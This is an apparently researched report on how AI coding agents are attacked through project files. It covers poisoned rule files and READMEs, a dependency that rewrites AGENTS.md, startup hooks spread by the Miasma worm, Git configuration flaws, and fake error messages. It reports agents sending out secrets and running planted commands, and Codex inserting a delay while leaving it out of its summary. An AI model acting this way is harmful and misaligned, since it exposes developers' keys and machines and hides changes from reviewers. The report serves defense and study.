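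Requiring approval for commands would not have fully solved the problem either. In another test, the planted text contained an instruction to add the unwanted step to the project's own code. In 277 of 314 runs, the resulting file contained that step, ready for the developer to run later. Liu and colleagues, who reported their findings to the vendors, advise developers to vet rule files before importing them and to limit what their editors may do.

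Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, did the same for READMEs. They collected 500 from GitHub projects in five programming languages and added a step that would send a private file to an outside server. They then had Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up the projects. They counted an attack as successful only if the right file arrived at their server, a stricter test than Liu and colleagues used. The attack still succeeded in up to 85% of runs.

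How the step described the transfer strongly affected whether the agent complied. The agent usually complied when told to copy the file to a server or upload it to a shared drive, but rarely when told to email the same file. Each variant had only seven trials, of which copying to a server succeeded in 57% to 100% and emailing in 14% to 29%. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky without learning that a file transfer can have the same result.

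The agent also followed links from the README to other files and obeyed the instructions in them. The paper shows the success rates for these linked instructions only in a chart. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports a rate of about 91% for instructions two links away, even though the paper's summary gives a maximum of 85%. The rate fell beyond two links.

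Kao and colleagues also asked 15 people, mostly computing and engineering students, to review three READMEs each. None identified the planted step. In 53.3% of the reviews, they reported nothing unusual, and in another 40% they complained only about grammar or phrasing. The researchers asked them to look for unclear sentences and didn't mention security. The task was therefore closer to a maintainer reading a volunteer's documentation fix, and the result is weak evidence of how a security engineer would do.

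When asked whether a README was safe, GPT-4o and o3 flagged 90% of the poisoned files and none of the harmless ones. These results are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that automatic detectors are also unreliable. But when the planted step was in a linked file, GPT-4o caught only 30% and o3 only 10%. Scanning the README alone can't detect a step in another file, so scanning each file as the agent opens it should work better than scanning the README once at the start.

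### How the developer's request changes the risk

Liu and colleagues reworded the developer's request and found that it hardly mattered. With each of five versions, including one that asked for something quite different, the agent carried out 15 to 19 of 20 planted instructions. This makes sense for a file that enters the prompt every time, but the request determines which other files the agent opens and runs.

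In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied that case in 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 real repositories. They put malicious code in a configuration or test file, so the agent could trigger it without following a written instruction, just by running the project's code while doing what the developer had asked. The researchers varied the task and the wording of the request, basing the wording on requests that developers had posted on social media.

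The task made the greatest difference. The planted code sent out a secret in 45.5% of runs when the developer asked the agent to run the tests, but in 8.6% when the developer asked it to fix a bug, although the code was in the test file both times. Codex also warned the developer in only 9.4% of runs when it was running tests, compared with 34.9% when it was setting up the project. Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent setting up a project treats the configuration as something to check, while one running tests treats the test files as tools. That explanation fits the cases they describe, but the planted code was in a different file for each of these two tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

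The phrasing of the request had a much smaller effect. Attack success ranged from 20.5% for very terse requests to 26.5% for careless ones full of typing errors, and only the rate for terse requests differed significantly from the rate for plain ones. The paper gives two incompatible explanations. It says in one place that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned file, and in another that it makes the agent do less and never reach the file. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since in the only pair of runs the paper compares in detail, the agent made 37 tool calls for the terse request and 52 for the other.

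Giving the agent security rules raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%, but attacks succeeded about as often as before, in many cases because the warning came after the code had run. GPT-5.5 in Codex was no safer than GPT-5.4, while only 6.6% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. For GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 22.6% in Codex to 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source agent. It also finished fewer tasks in OpenCode, so it may have avoided some attacks by running less of the project.

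### When a dependency rewrites the instructions

AGENTS.md can change after a developer reads it in the repository and before the agent does. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how NVIDIA's security testers showed this in a simulated project that used a small library they had written for the test. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting that the program printed. When the build ran the library's code, the library checked whether it was in a Codex environment and, if so, wrote its own AGENTS.md into the project folder.

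Codex accepted the new file as the project's instructions. It added a five-minute delay to the program instead of making the change the developer had requested. As the file instructed, it left the delay out of its summary, which a reviewer would read first. The summary described the requested change. Codex also added a comment asking other AI tools not to mention the delay, which was still visible in the code.

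The assumption that everything in AGENTS.md comes from the project was wrong. The library's developers put their own text in that file, which gave it the same authority as the team's rules, although nobody on the team had written, read or approved it.

NVIDIA reported this attack to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. It seems reasonable, because a library that can write AGENTS.md can usually also write to the source files, and this one could have inserted the delay directly.

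But a malicious library can only make changes that the attacker wrote in advance, while an agent can adapt a change to code the attacker has never seen and write a plausible explanation for it. The change also appears as the agent's work, where the team expects to see the agent's edits. OpenAI's answer therefore covers what the attacker can do to the machine better than it covers what the attacker can get past a reviewer.

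NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions of dependencies, watching for unexpected file changes and restricting who can write to the instruction file. A harness could also load only the version of AGENTS.md in the project's commit history. This check would have excluded the library's file, which was never in that history, without anyone judging its content. It wouldn't help against hostile text that a maintainer had already merged.

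### Why treating files as data is not enough

The simplest defense against all these attacks is to treat the text in files as data and never obey it. This sacrifices almost nothing for file names and most dependency documentation, because hardly anybody uses them to direct an agent. But a team writes AGENTS.md so that agents will follow it, and the file would be pointless if an agent read "every fix needs a new test" only as information about the project. Similarly, a developer who asks an agent to install a project wants it to carry out the steps in the README. Attackers exploit the same trust that makes the agent useful, a problem Kao and colleagues call the Trusted Executor Dilemma.

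One solution is for the agent to judge each instruction by its relevance and risk, as in OpenAI's Model Spec. Kao and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with more checking for more sensitive actions. This would stop many attacks. The file in NVIDIA's test contained an instruction to ignore the developer's request, which any relevance test should reject. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 also seems to have judged risk to some extent, since no README got it to delete the account file.

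The approach is much weaker when the malicious step looks like routine setup. Kao and colleagues' agent sent private files out through ordinary transfers, which are common in installation guides. Adding a database function sounds safer than deleting a system file, but the function in Guo and colleagues' test would have let attackers into the database. Attackers can choose how to describe an action and have good reason to make it sound routine.

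Relevance to the current task is also a loose test for instruction files, because they set standing rules unrelated to any particular task, such as how to format code or which checks to run before a commit. An agent that obeyed a file's style rules but ignored its commands would miss most of any testing workflow, since these workflows consist largely of commands. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* cites testing workflows as one of the most common subjects in these files.

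Suppose the booking service's AGENTS.md tells agents to upload the test report to an outside service after every run. Many teams do this to track how well their tests cover the code. The step sounds harmless, and a careful agent could reasonably follow it. But if a stranger added the line and controls the address, and the tests use real bookings, the upload sends customers' details to that stranger. The wording could be identical in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart without finding out who added the line and who runs the service.

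## Project files that run code when a folder is opened

Some project files name a program, which ordinary software such as the harness, the editor or Git then starts, sometimes as soon as a developer opens the folder. A planted sentence in a README, by contrast, has no effect unless a model reads and obeys it, and newer models often don't obey. Training models to resist prompt injection doesn't protect against a program started this way, because no model decides whether it runs. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't help either, since it judges the actions that the agent proposes.

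### The Miasma worm

On June 3, 2026, an attacker used both kinds of file in one commit to mantine-datatable, an open-source project. The commit was part of the spread of Miasma, a worm (malicious software that copies itself from victim to victim). SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that the commit was titled as a routine dependency update but updated no dependencies. One of its six files contained the malware, and each of the other five was set up to start it through a different developer tool.

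For Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, the attacker added a startup hook, which is a command that the harness runs when a session begins. For the editor VS Code, the attacker added a task that runs when the folder opens, so developers who never used an agent were also at risk. A fourth file changed the project's test script so that anyone who ran the tests, human or agent, would also run the malware. Only the file for Cursor relied on persuading the model. It was a rule that Cursor always includes in the model's context, and it presented the malware as a setup step that the project needed. A suspicious model could have refused to follow that rule, but the hooks in Claude Code and Gemini CLI run without any decision by the model.

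The malware looked for passwords and access keys, and used stolen GitHub tokens to spread to other repositories that the victim could change. It reached five projects belonging to the same developer within 49 seconds. SafeDep found the startup hooks in 123 repositories, including an official Microsoft Azure project, where the attacker had used a real contributor's stolen token. GitHub's search misses some branches, so the true number is probably higher. The number of poisoned repositories is also a poor guide to how many machines ran the malware.

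Cloning an infected project was harmless, but opening the clone in one of these tools could run the malware. This contradicts developers' long-held assumption that they can safely clone a project to read its source. SafeDep advises anyone with an infected copy to delete it without opening it and clone a version from before the attack.

### Why a project can name programs

These features exist to save developers work. According to Tenable, a security company, developers use startup hooks to set up their environment, load credentials and check tool versions. Hooks can also make an agent safer. *Hooks*, part of Mistral AI's documentation for its coding agent, suggests using them to block dangerous tool calls or log what the agent does.

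A project can also define servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents extra tools such as database access. Some run on other companies' computers, but the harness starts local ones as programs on the developer's own machine. Git also has helper programs, such as ones that find changed files faster in a large project.

Teams keep such settings in the repository so that everyone has the same ones. Anthropic describes Claude Code's project settings as a file that teams check into source control and share. In the booking service, a startup hook could launch a test database for every developer each morning. But anyone who can change the settings file can choose a program that runs on all their colleagues' machines. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* therefore calls such a file "an execution primitive, not metadata". It also says that almost nobody reviews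 these files, which is plausible, though SafeDep gives no data to support it.

### What the trust prompt asks

Many agents show a folder-trust prompt the first time a developer starts them in a folder, before loading the project's settings. If the developer declines, the agent typically works in a limited, read-only way or not at all. If the developer accepts, the harness loads the settings along with any hooks and servers they define. Claude Code saves the answer for that folder, so it doesn't ask again the next day.

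Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared the prompts of four command-line agents in May 2026. All four defaulted to "yes", and pressing Enter immediately started the project's MCP servers. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, and Cursor's agent warned about them without listing them. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI asked only a general question about the folder.

Claude Code's prompt read, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and stated that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". That understated the permission, because a local server runs with the developer's full access and can read keys and other projects anywhere on the disk. An older version had warned that the project's server file could run code and had let the developer trust the folder with the servers switched off.

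Anthropic's current documentation says that servers defined by a project have their own approval prompt, which some sessions skip. In the version Adversa AI tested, a project's settings could approve the project's own servers, so the developer saw only the general prompt. Anthropic already ignores auto-mode rules in the same settings files, and its reason seems to apply to servers too.

### Code that ran before the answer

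Some agents ran a project's code before the developer had answered the prompt. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws in seven command-line agents, which the security firm Manifold Security published on September 1, 2026. When these agents start, they usually run Git to check which branch the project is on and which files have changed. Git first reads the project's local settings, and if those name a helper program, Git runs it. Because the harness itself had started Git, the helper ran outside the sandbox that confines the model's commands, and no approval request appeared.

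| Agent | When the project's program ran | State on September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the developer accepted the trust prompt | Fixed |
| Claude Code, cloud review feature | Before the developer accepted the trust prompt | Open |
| Hermes Agent | Before the developer accepted the trust prompt | Open |
| Qwen Code | Before the developer signed in | Open |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | Open |
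| goose | When the developer started a code review, before goose contacted a model | Fixed |

The makers of Codex and Cursor, the other two agents, had also released fixes. OpenAI published three entries on the same day in the CVE list, the public catalog of security flaws, and credited three unrelated research groups. Each entry covers a different Git setting that could make Codex run a stranger's program. According to one entry, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), the program ran "without a workspace-trust prompt, command approval, or interaction with a model".

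An ordinary clone doesn't copy a repository's local Git settings, so to exploit these flaws an attacker has to deliver the project as a complete folder, for example in a ZIP archive or on a USB stick. This makes the flaws much harder to exploit widely than Miasma's startup files, which any clone includes. For one of OpenAI's three flaws, the vulnerability tracker OffSeq listed no reports of real attacks as of December 1. But clients and job applicants send projects as archives, and the recipient may well open one in an agent to see what it contains.

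Other flaws did affect cloned projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports an earlier finding by Manifold that a cloned project could run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before Cursor asked whether to trust the project, even with the sandbox on. Cursor fixed the flaw within three days but classed the report as having no security impact. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the Cursor editor looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder, and so could run a program that a stranger had put there. The security firm Mindgard had told Cursor seven months earlier, but Cursor still hadn't fixed it.

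VS Code had a flaw like the one Manifold found, which Microsoft fixed in 2021 by blocking all Git operations until the user trusts the folder. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, thinks Anthropic chose a weaker fix, which removes dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git. Any new feature that calls Git then needs the same protection, and a programmer may forget to add it. Claude Code's history fits this reading. A November 2025 version stopped the startup check from running before the prompt, but Manifold found the same behavior again in a June 2026 version. The cloud review feature, which Anthropic added after the first fix, had a separate flaw. Paddo tested a newer version in September and found that the startup flaw had been fixed.

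### What a yes covers

Vendors usually treat code that runs before the prompt as a flaw, but they disagree with researchers about code that runs afterwards. Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report on the grounds that a developer who accepts the prompt consents to the project's whole configuration. PromptArmor, another security firm, quotes a similar reply about Codex: "End-user already accepting the risk." Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set that boundary, but objects that the prompt doesn't show people what they are accepting.

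The vendors' view makes sense for a project the developer is about to work on. Anyone who trusts the booking service will soon run its tests, which gives its code the same access as a startup hook, so a second warning would add little protection. But people also open a folder to find out whether they should trust it. PromptArmor's examples are a developer evaluating a dependency, an employer reviewing a candidate's code and a maintainer assessing a pull request. They have to decide whether to trust the folder before the agent can help them examine it.

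Criminals have already exploited project files that run code when a folder is opened. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) discusses a campaign, first described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. VS Code then ran a task that the attackers had put in the project files. The victims had approved VS Code's trust prompt, but the recruiters had misled them about the project, and nothing in the prompt would have shown them the mistake.

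The argument from consent is weakest when an agent runs unattended, for example to check each pull request. Claude Code then shows no trust prompt, because there is nobody to answer it. In Adversa AI's demonstration on its own test project, a server defined in the repository started anyway and sent out a secret that the researchers had planted. Adversa AI recommends running unattended agents only on branches whose changes somebody has reviewed, and keeping production passwords away from them.

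Adversa AI also objects that Claude Code's warnings don't match the dangers. If a project's settings try to switch off permission requests, a red warning appears with "No, exit" selected. A project that starts its own server got no such warning, although the server runs without the model deciding to start it. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an additional layer of defense. That explains how the difference arose, but a developer who sees no red warning may still infer that nothing serious is about to happen.

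Companies can act before the vendors settle this. Claude Code lets an administrator disable project-defined servers on every machine, and a repository can't override that policy. Adversa AI's Polyakov has rarely seen companies use the option, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

### When the folder changes after the yes

Under the vendors' rule, a developer who trusted the booking service in January has also trusted whatever a new contractor adds to it in July. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all worked this way. An attacker who got a changed server definition into a trusted project could run a program on a developer's machine the next time that developer downloaded the latest changes and started the agent. Mindgard reported this to the three companies in February 2026,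 and all three closed the reports without treating the behavior as a flaw.

Anthropic answered that trusting a folder means trusting its future contents too, and that developers should rely on code review to catch bad changes. On this view, the third premise of the argument for local files, that vetting stays valid, depends on the quality of each later review. Mindgard doubts that reviewers would notice one changed word in a settings file among forty other changed files, especially if they don't know that the word starts a program. The person who approves the change may also be someone other than the developer whose machine will run it.

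OpenAI instead objected that asking again after every change could cause approval fatigue, and that several tools might each ask about the same change. Mindgard replies that server and hook definitions rarely change once a team has set them up, so most developers would go weeks without seeing a prompt. But Mindgard gives no count of how often real projects change these settings, and a team still experimenting with its agents would see more prompts.

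Other tools already ask users to approve a server again after it changes. VS Code does this whenever the server's configuration changes. Cursor used to tie approval to the server's name, so an attacker could keep the name and replace the command behind it. Cursor fixed this in 2025.

### Approval tied to exact content

The usual way to detect such a change is with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character gives a different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256 nobody has a practical way to make two different files match. The harness stores the hash when the developer approves a definition, and at the next start it runs the program only if

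H(current definition) = H(approved definition)

where H is the hash function. If the two differ, Mindgard proposes that the harness should pause, show what changed and who changed it, and ask again. Pinning a plugin to an exact version rests on a similar idea.

OpenAI's Codex now runs a new or changed hook only after the developer has reviewed its exact definition, even in a folder the developer already trusts. This improves on trusting a folder, because approving a hook in January would not approve a different one in July.

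Datadog found two gaps in Codex's hook review. First, the hash covers the hook's definition but not the scripts it calls. If the booking team approves a hook that runs a setup script, a contractor can later rewrite the script without changing the hash. Second, only hooks get this review. When Datadog tested a trusted project that defined an MCP server, Codex started the server before the first prompt without asking again. Claude Code had no such review for hooks, and Datadog used the project's settings to make it run a program from the repository in place of the real Git.

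Mindgard's proposal would close part of the first gap by also hashing the scripts and any files they refer to. This works for a short, self-contained script. But if the booking service's hook runs the test suite, it can reach nearly all of the project's code and its dependencies. Hashing all of that would trigger a new prompt after almost every commit, causing the fatigue OpenAI warned about, while hashing less would let an attacker change the unhashed files without triggering a prompt. A script can also download code when it runs, and hashing local files doesn't cover that code.

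A matching hash shows only that the content is the same as before. If the developer approved a malicious hook, the harness will keep running it. Hashing also would not have stopped Manifold's attacks, in which the program ran before the agent had checked any approval. For unfamiliar projects, Datadog advises developers to "treat trusting a project like running its setup script" and to open the project in a disposable environment that holds no passwords or keys, where malicious code may still run but will have little to steal.

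## Build logs, test results and error messages

When the booking agent runs the tests, the log that comes back may contain messages that strangers wrote, perhaps years ago and in another country. The log seems even more local than a file because the developer's own machine has just produced it, but the machine only printed those messages. An agent that trusts text based on which machine produced it will give them the same standing as the developer's own notes.

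### The authors of one log line

Suppose one line of the booking service's test log contains a warning that the booking "Riverside Juniors, 23:55" has no time zone, and a recommendation to install a newer time-zone package. The harness got this line from the shell with the rest of the log. The test program printed the line, but the program's developers wrote only the beginning, which contains the test's name and a line number.

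The warning comes from the date library, whose source code contains the sentence as a template with a gap for the booking. A volunteer wrote the template three years ago, and a maintainer merged it. The name in the gap comes from the test data, a copy of real bookings, so a customer once typed it into a web form. At least three people therefore contributed to the line. None of the three is the developer who owns the machine or has any authority over the agent.

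Someone could trace the template through the library's history in an afternoon, but the customer's words have no such history, and the agent sees both as one string. How a harness could label the mixture is a taint-tracking question.

### Why agents act on error messages

An agent has good reason to take build logs, test results and error messages seriously. When a developer asks it to fix a failing test, the log is the best evidence of why the test fails. The log also describes what this version of the code just did on this machine, whereas a README may be years out of date. *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* (Krishnamurthi and Flatt, 2026) reports that agents repaired fewer type errors, which occur when code uses the wrong kind of value, once detail was removed from the error messages.

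Agents are also expected to fix errors, and they lean towards making changes. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents given reports of bugs that had already been fixed made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases.

Many error messages contain advice as well as a diagnosis. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 messages from 150 widely used MCP servers and found that 949 of them included a next step for the reader. They then made tool calls fail, varied the wording of the error, and checked whether five OpenAI models still finished the task. The agents could only call tools and had no terminal.

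When a login had expired and the error message gave only the cause, the agents finished 82% of the tasks. Adding a suggestion to run a terminal command cut this to 45%. The largest model, GPT-6 Astra, fell from 75% to 6%. Most of the agents that failed stopped, although they had a login tool that would have solved the problem. The suggestion was good advice for a human developer, not an attack, but the agents took it literally.

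In this case an agent does best to believe the cause given in the message and ignore the advice. When Xu and Wu had a small model delete the advice and keep the cause, the agents again finished 82% of the tasks. But deleting the advice would do harm in other cases. When a server refused a call because of too many requests, agents that read only the cause finished 5% of the tasks, compared with 88% when the message named the call to repeat. When the agent lacked a permission, the repair rate was zero with the cause alone and 53% when the message named the login tool.

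Believing what a log says while ignoring any orders in it is also a weak defense against an attacker, who can rephrase an order as a diagnosis. Instead of "install this package", the attacker writes "the test fails because this package is missing". As with the forged signing key, an agent that believes the false statement may then install the package on its own initiative.

### Two attacks through error messages

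In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI systems, published a demonstration of an attack that used an ordinary-looking error message. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The project's package would not start until it was set up, and its error message named the setup command. Claude Code ran that command, as most developers would have. The setup script then fetched text from a source the attacker controlled and ran it as a command, which gave the attacker control of the machine with the developer's access rights.

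Claude Code assumed that a package's advice on fixing its own error was safe to follow. It never saw the harmful text, which was never in the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the developer everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code. The demonstration shows that the attack can work but gives no success rate.

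The other attack used error reports from a team's own application. Many teams collect these with Sentry, an error-tracking service, and let their agents read them through MCP. Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, found that outsiders could submit false reports containing a supposed fix, formatted to look just like Sentry's own advice. Tenet calls this "agentjacking". *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and that Tenet found 2,388 organizations vulnerable to it. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* adds that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.

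The agents had treated a report in the team's own account as evidence of a real crash. Sentry can't guarantee that a report is real, because it has to accept reports from copies of an application that run in strangers' browsers. Tenet informed Sentry of the problem on June 3. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry called it "technically not defensible" and added only a filter for one string. That leaves the defense to the agents, which ran the planted commands even when told to ignore untrusted data.

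Attackers also write fake error messages. Willison (2026) describes an attack that the researcher Adnan Khan found against Cline, a coding agent whose developers used Claude Code to sort bug reports. Anybody could file a report, and a title worded like a tool's error message could get Claude to run a command.

### The same text in three places

In October 2026, Fu, Wu and colleagues tested how much it matters that text arrives as an error. Their paper, *CARI*, is named after Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection, an attack in which one part of a system sends hostile text to an agent working on another part. In their terms, a backend service has diagnostic authority, because it may report its own failures, but no action authority over the files and keys of the developer who calls it.

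The researchers built a small to-do application in four programming languages and gave the attacker control of its backend. They asked an agent to repair a failing test. When the agent triggered the failure, the backend returned an error message that presented an unnecessary action, such as sending out a dummy key or loosening a file's permissions, as part of the repair. They tried ten attacks on five models, with 15 trials for each combination of attack, model and language, and counted a success only when the agent completed the action. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable model, at 99.0%, and GPT-5.4-mini the least, at 86.3%.

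Those trials used a simple research harness. In commercial products the attacks succeeded less often, at 61.3% for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Both products completely blocked some attacks as originally worded, but vaguer wording raised the success rate of two of these from zero to between 33% and 47%. All five models were small or outdated by October 2026, and no human approved the agents' actions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the attacks would succeed against a supervised agent with a current flagship model.

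The most useful result comes from a smaller experiment in which Fu and colleagues put identical text in three places. The developer's request directed the agent to the text each time, so the agent always read it. The table shows how often the agent then carried out the unwanted action.

| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document written beforehand | 8.9% | 2.2% |
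| A log connected with the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned when the agent ran the test | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The attacker wrote the text in all three cases, so a rule based on authorship would treat them alike. But the models gave the most weight to text that resulted from their own actions. The wording may explain part of the gap, because advice on recovering from a failed test suits a live failure better than a document. This would fit the findings of Guo and colleagues, whose planted setup steps worked best in READMEs. In both experiments, models seem to have followed text most when it was of a kind that usually appears in that place.

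A general warning about unsafe instructions in output helped little, and the attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy that banned whole classes of action cut those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. But the models then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests, and neither ever added the team's own deployment key when a test required it. Fu and colleagues suggest limiting which actions each component's output can trigger, though they did not build such a system.

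### Why scanning the repository first is not enough

A developer who scans a project for hostile text before letting an agent into it can catch sentences in stored files, including the template for the time-zone warning. The scan can't check the finished log line, which doesn't exist until the test runs and inserts the customer's words. A program can also assemble a hostile message from harmless pieces or receive one from a server, as in Fu and colleagues' tests. In one, their backend behaved normally until the agent made a particular request. In another, it chose each new message based on what the agent had already done, and led three models through a sequence of three attacks in every trial.

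Running the tests once in a disposable environment and reading the log is better, but it covers only that run. The library in NVIDIA's demonstration checked whether Codex was present before doing anything unusual, so a trial run without Codex would have looked normal. A more advanced scanner can't fully solve this problem because, as computer scientists have known since the 1930s, no general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do.

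Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that no scanner would ever catch their attack. The repository contained a script that ran whatever it downloaded, and a good scanner or a careful reviewer could flag that script even though the final command wasn't in the repository. Scanning in advance is worthwhile for finding such scripts, as long as nobody takes a clean result to mean that later output is safe.

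The harness can also scan output when it arrives, as Anthropic's probe does with shell output. This covers messages that didn't exist when an earlier scan ran. In the 0DIN case, the scan would still have had little to find, because the error message was true. The package did need its setup command, and the harm came from what that command did.

### Replacing free text with structured results

The harness could protect the agent from hostile instructions in test output by withholding free text. Many test programs can save results in a structured format, with separate fields for the test's name, its outcome and the time it took. But these formats usually also have a field for the failure message, which can contain hostile text. The structure protects the agent only if every field has a narrow type, such as a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list.

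In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested a way to protect a coding agent from instructions planted in bug reports. One model read the untrusted report and passed on only the kind of bug, chosen from a list, and file numbers, line numbers and a few similar fields. A second model planned repairs from this summary, and a third, which could edit the code, never saw the report. On 180 real bugs, the success rate of a planted instruction fell from 98.9% to zero. The share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%, which the researchers attribute to the loss of the report's natural language.

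The protection comes from how little a fixed list can carry. A choice among *n* options conveys at most

log₂ *n* bits

of information. *L3M* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which an isolated model reads a web page and returns one of three words. The page's author can then influence the main agent by at most 1.58 bits per reading, provided that the agent doesn't also open the page itself and that nothing leaks through timing or failures.

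For the midnight bug, the agent needs to know which test failed and on which line, along with the expected and actual dates, and all of these fit into narrow fields. This treatment would remove the time-zone warning, though, because the warning explains a cause that nobody listed in advance. Agents need such explanations most when an error is new to them, which is also when a fixed list is least likely to include them.

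Structured results can also be false. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception, since a hostile report can still point the agent to the wrong lines. Test results are even harder to trust, because the project's code often runs in the same process as the test program. A malicious dependency could change a failure into a pass, and the result would still be correctly formatted.

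Deleting only the advice, as Xu and Wu did, keeps more of the explanation. Their filter removed the advice from 752 of 764 real messages, but left the rest of the text unchanged in only 548. Those messages also had honest authors, whereas an attacker could phrase an instruction as the cause of the problem or aim it at the filter.

Another compromise is to pass on only short free text. In Hu, Jacob and colleagues' *Twin Agent* (2026), one model reads an untrusted bug report and sends hints of up to 100 characters to a second model, which does the work. The second model solved none of the 232 tasks without hints and 62.5% with them, about as many as an undefended agent. The standard attacks never succeeded, and a stronger attack designed for this system succeeded in 4.7% of tasks. A hint can carry up to about 657 bits if it uses the 95 ordinary keyboard characters, far more than a choice from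 a list, so the system's safety depends on how hard it is to write a working attack in so little text.

Neither experiment restricted what the working agent read when it ran a command. Hu and colleagues gave it the full output, because an agent repairing software has to run commands, see what failed and revise its diagnosis. Their design therefore protects the agent from instructions a stranger puts in a bug report, but not from those in a dependency's error messages.

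## How common hostile text is, and how often models obey it

Researchers planted most of the hostile text described so far. Their experiments show what can happen when an agent reads it. To judge the risk, a developer also needs to know how often such text appears in real projects and how often current models obey it.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for text aimed at AI agents. They covered 142.7 million pull requests, comments and issues (bug reports and requests that people file with a project), including every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. They also covered the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, a rough measure of popularity.

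In a trial on one month of activity, a search for suspicious phrases returned 123 matches, but 116 were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection or testing for it. Nakibly and Babo therefore looked for hidden text, which an agent receives in the raw file but GitHub doesn't show on the page. Nearly all the text they eventually found was in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that aren't displayed.

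Most hidden text is harmless, so they narrowed it down in several steps.

| Step | Issues, pull requests and comments left |
|---|---|
| Start | 142,716,078 |
| Search for hidden text, ignoring known bots | 4,902,477 |
| Screening by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Second check by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Removal of text from projects' own templates | 5,251 |
| Manual review of every remaining item | 2,281 |

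The template step removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden notes, into each new issue or pull request, so the maintainers' notes can look like text the contributor hid.

Manual review mattered most for the attacks. The stronger model had labeled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32. They found another 11 among items the model had given milder labels. A team that let a similar scanner block files automatically would mostly block harmless ones.

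Two thirds of the 2,281 confirmed texts were projects' notes to their own agents. For example, an agent might leave a hidden note claiming a task so that the others skip it. Another 374 were instructions about what an AI system should write, such as a request that an AI reviewer comment in Japanese, and 345 were restrictions on what agents could do or requests that they identify themselves. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The overall rate of AI-directed hidden text more than doubled between June and September because more projects were coordinating their own agents, while attacks showed no clear trend.

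### Who writes the text and whose agent reads it

A project's maintainers write its README, and the agents of people who use the project read it. A hostile README therefore harms users, and it usually requires a maintainer willing to attack them or an outsider who gets a change past the maintainers. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, however, and the maintainers' own agents read it, so a hostile issue harms the project.

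When the booking team's agent opens the date library's README, it is reading text from someone else's project. If the team also runs an agent that sorts incoming bug reports, any stranger can write to that agent directly. The issue figures are more relevant to the bug-report agent. The README figures are closer to the question of local files, because a README arrives on the developer's disk with the project.

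The attacks in issues and pull requests were rare but often tailored to their targets. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's own tools or output fields, which an attacker could learn only by reading the project's setup. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies. The most common aim was to steal passwords or keys. Thirty-four were still online and intact on November 10, some in issues that the maintainers had closed months earlier.

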